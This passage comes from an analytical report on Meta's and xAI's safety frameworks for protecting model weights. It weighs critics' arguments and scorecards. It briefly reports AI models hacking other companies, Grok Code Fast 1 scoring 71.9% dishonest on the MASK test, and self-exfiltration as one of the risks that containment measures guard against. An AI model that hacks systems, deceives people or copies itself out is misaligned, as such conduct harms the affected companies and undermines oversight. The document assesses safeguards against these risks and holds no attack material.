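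An incident in July 2026 reflects badly on how xAI handled its users' data but has less bearing on weights, because it does not show whether anyone could get data out of xAI's systems. Users found that Grok Build could upload the entire directory in which they ran it to xAI's cloud storage. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) cites one user who saw it upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and a password database. According to Eastmoney's *马斯克旗下SpaceXAI宣布开源Grok Build* (2026), the company replied that users had always been able to turn off uploads, that it had disabled data retention by default and that it was deleting the data it had kept.

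Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by July the company was operating as SpaceXAI and SpaceX had gone public. The June framework still names xAI LLC as the company behind it. The most informative change since the takeover is in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a share prospectus of 1 June 2026, which lists model weights among the assets that attackers could compromise. It also warns that states, organised groups and corporate spies attack SpaceX's systems or those of its suppliers and "in some cases succeed". The warning covers the whole company, including rockets and satellites, and does not report a theft of weights. It is not an admission that Grok is poorly protected, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of.

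SpaceX also tells investors that its AI business rents some of its computing power from outside cloud providers, and that it does not control the security measures of outside companies that store its information. It does not disclose whether any of these companies hold Grok's weights. If any do, protecting the weights depends partly on those companies' security, which the June framework's security passage does not mention.

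## What do critics call weak, and do the criticisms hold?

Most of the detailed criticism of Meta's and xAI's frameworks dates from 2025 and concerns versions the companies have since replaced. Zach Stein-Perlman, who built the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, reviewed Meta's first framework in February 2025 and xAI's August version about two weeks after it appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also criticised Meta's first framework.

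The broadest assessment from 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its reviewers used Meta's April 2026 framework but xAI's August 2025 text, which xAI had already replaced in December and again on 30 June.

### No measurable level of security

Neither company says, in terms an outsider could check, how hard its weights would be to steal. Critics have mostly made this point about risk thresholds in general. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers told Meta to make its thresholds measurable, and credited Google DeepMind with using RAND's security levels well. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies, all of which scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable"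 without giving measurable conditions.

The criticism holds for weight security in both companies' 2026 frameworks, because Meta does not describe its baseline controls and xAI has not published its Security Goal.

Naming a RAND level such as SL3 would fix only part of this, because outsiders would learn which attackers a company hopes to stop but not whether it can stop them. They could later show that the company had fallen short of that level, though, which they can't do if the company never describes its baseline.

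### No link between security and capability

Many companies promise stronger security for more dangerous models. METR quotes Microsoft's promise to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and to give critical-risk models its strongest safeguards. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels matched to model capability, and the highest is meant to withstand determined, state-supported attempts at theft. Stein-Perlman complained that xAI's August 2025 text mentioned no future security plans.

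This charge is wrong about Meta, which has tied security to its risk ratings since 2025.

The criticism holds for every version of xAI's framework so far. The yearly review that xAI promised in June 2026 could lead to stronger security, but nothing obliges xAI to strengthen it when a model becomes more dangerous. xAI could reply that a single standard for every model is safer, because a model would not be left poorly protected if testers underestimated its danger. That would be a good answer if the standard were known to be high, since a developer that could already withstand state hackers would have little need for a series of security levels.

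### xAI's claim of adequate security

In August 2025, xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated non-state actor. Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) called this claim "not credible". He argued that few technology companies are that secure, that even Google does not claim to be, and that xAI had given no reason to think it was better protected than its competitors.

That is a judgement about what is likely, and a reader who trusts xAI more could reject it. His argument about insiders is harder to dismiss. An outside attacker can bribe or trick an employee, so a company vulnerable to its own staff is vulnerable to many other people too. A week after xAI made its claim, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Since xAI's claim plausibly covered code as well as weights, Musk was describing the kind of theft xAI said it could prevent.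 The engineer may have copied the code before 20 August, though, in which case xAI could say it had fixed the problem by then.

Stein-Perlman also pointed to reports that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. This was a serious privacy failure, but it is poor evidence about weight security, because a company would normally store and protect weights separately from user conversations.

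He suggested that xAI could support its claim without helping attackers by letting an auditor comment publicly, publishing penetration test results with the sensitive details removed, or at least explaining why it believed the claim. xAI had not replied when he republished the review a week later. Mowshowitz agreed with him.

The controls and SOC 2 audits that xAI cited in its later frameworks address only a small part of the criticism. xAI has responded mainly by dropping the claim that critics challenged. That makes the framework more honest, but outsiders now know less about which attacks xAI believes it can stop.

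### xAI's missed deadline

In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised an updated policy within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its deadline, and Stein-Perlman repeated the point in his review. The criticism is correct, since the update took six months.

It is less clear how much the delay matters. A late document does not make weights easier to steal, and xAI has since revised its framework twice. But the delay left xAI with only an unimplemented draft when it launched Grok 4, its most capable model, in July 2025, after the deadline and before the new text. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model had no meaningful safeguards at launch.

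### Meta's commercial exception

One commenter in the online debate of February 2025 argued that Meta's promise to protect critical-risk models against theft was meaningless, because the words "commercially practicable" in effect let Meta protect the weights only when it suited the company.

This goes slightly too far, because a company that has promised practicable security would struggle to defend leaving out a cheap, standard control. The exception does matter for expensive measures, such as isolated networks or special hardware, which RAND thought necessary to defend against states.

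Meta kept the exception in April 2026, and it matters more now that Meta no longer stops developing a critical model by default. Meta may therefore hold the weights of such a model for longer and train more capable versions of it. The exception has probably not yet made a practical difference, because Meta has not rated any of its Muse models as critical in its published reports.

### Loose rules on open release

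The Center for AI Policy objected to the narrow wording of Meta's 2025 thresholds. The center could not tell whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. It also noted that a model needed all the capabilities an attack required, so a model that helped with one important step might not meet the threshold.

Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz saw a similar loophole in the baseline Meta used to measure uplift. The baseline was existing resources, including existing AI models, so a dangerous model might pass because a competitor's was equally dangerous. Mowshowitz worried that Meta would cite a risk in a competitor's closed model to justify publishing the weights of a similar model. The competitor could monitor its users and withdraw its model, but Meta could do neither after publishing the weights.

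The April 2026 framework addresses much of this criticism. Its new test covers help with a single important step, and Meta can no longer exclude an outcome because a competitor's model already makes it possible. That loophole remains only in the uplift studies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still complained that Meta "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". This fairly describes Meta's remaining conditions, but the reviewers don't credit Meta for the outcomes it can no longer exclude.

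Stein-Perlman also objected that Meta could avoid its rule to stop development by narrowing the "proposed deployment context", meaning how it planned to offer the model. The phrase is still in part of the definition of critical risk. But narrowing the context should be of little use to Meta for an open release, since anyone can download the model and use it in any context.

Mowshowitz also argued that a developer making an irreversible decision should allow for tools that do not exist yet. In 2025 Meta considered whether a threat could be carried out at the time of the assessment. Meta has since promised to retrain a model in the dangerous field before publishing the weights. This accounts for the removal of safeguards but accounts less well for future tools, because a test at the time of release cannot include software written a year later.

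The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework. Meta broke no promise, because the framework did not then require public reports. The 2026 version does, which addresses the criticism in principle, but the full report on Muse Spark Open is missing, so the criticism applies again.

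The Center for AI Policy also complained that no American law required Meta to keep its promises. California has since changed that with SB 53. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would have little effect on Meta, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

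Mowshowitz found no procedure for deployment decisions, no veto points and no thresholds in xAI's August 2025 framework. The claim about thresholds is wrong, because xAI had set two, but they constrained the company very little. About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which by xAI's own account had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on the MASK test, above the limit of 50%. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding and had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, but the framework made no exception for either reason.

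xAI has since dropped both limits, and critics who wanted a rule for publishing weights still do not have one.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Meta's fullest public defence of open release is a 6,500-word essay that Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he argued a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and thought restricting access to foreign models would not work. Meta announced the same day that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it did in October as Muse Spark Open.

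*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes responses to the essay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He asked how Meta expected to control far more capable systems and called for governments to bring about a pause. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI is important, partly because people need it to defend voting and benefits systems against hackers. But he thought only Meta would gain if everyone used models designed by Meta.

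Zuckerberg and Lane have a point about concentration. If only three or four companies hold the best models, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and goodwill. This is a reason to publish some weights, but it doesn't help Meta decide which ones are safe to publish. A model that helps people make biological weapons would still do so even if its release reduced OpenAI's power. Aguirre's objection is also incomplete, because the hacking incidents show that developers can lose control of closed models too, although open release does make such an incident harder to end.

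Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". On this view, a competitor may learn whatever it can from a model's answers, and security has to protect only what the developer keeps private. xAI treats distillation as a security threat, so the two companies disagree about what a developer should protect.

### If open models are only months behind

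A developer might also argue that theft matters less if anyone will soon be able to download a similar model. Stein-Perlman accepts a version of this argument for misuse by ordinary customers. He thinks a developer needs to prevent only the help its model adds beyond what people can get from open models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards.

The Centre for Future Generations compared two models from 2025. Anthropic had strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because of weapons risks, while DeepSeek had openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on combined benchmarks. A thief who wanted general capability would therefore have gained little from stealing Opus 4. The think tank used the comparison to argue for common standards, since one company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model. It conceded that the benchmarks did not measure the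 weapons risks that worried Anthropic.

This concession limits the argument. Two models with similar average scores can differ greatly in their knowledge of virology or their ability to break into computers. A delay of a few months can also be valuable. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 and wrote working exploits, in some cases for under $50 a run. Someone who stole that model immediately could have attacked systems before their owners repaired them, but would have found far fewer unrepaired systems six months later.

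The argument is weakest for developers with a clear lead, who most need to guard their weights, because no open model yet matches theirs. It would also become circular if Meta used it, because Muse Spark Open raised the standard of what anyone can download, and the next developer can cite that as a reason to publish something slightly stronger.

### What the scorecards measure

The scorecards generally rank Meta and xAI below Anthropic, but they provide little evidence of whose model weights are safest. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains in their own fields against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades without fixed weights for the indicators. Meta answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not.

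SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates written frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In one 2025 round of ratings, when xAI had published only its draft, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | 35% |
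| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | C- | D+ (1.32) | 22% |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 18% |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers praised Meta's analysis of possible threats. They found no body at xAI with defined authority over deployment decisions and called the company's thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's D for its framework may be out of date, since the reviewers did not consider the controls that the company added in December.

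None of these grades measures weight security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it. The index has an indicator for whether developers stop users from removing safeguards through further training, which is relevant to open release, but the institute publishes grades only for whole domains.

In a December 2025 SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored companies on 65 criteria, including containment, which means security against theft and against a model copying itself out. Containment falls under risk treatment, where the median company scored 21%. Across all criteria, the median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. The study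 records only whether companies have made written commitments and does not test whether they keep them.

The same critics also find fault with the companies that score higher. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google DeepMind, despite its good safety research, got a low mark in 2025 because its policies contained few firm commitments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* found dangerous gaps in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute found that all three had weakened earlier promises to pause, and one of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged frameworks across the industry.

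This is a fair defence against the charge that Meta is unusually evasive, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind also make some of their strongest measures depend on what competitors do, and outsiders cannot inspect their security either. It is a weaker defence against the charge of vagueness, because both of those companies describe the attackers they plan for, and Meta could do the same without revealing anything useful to a thief.
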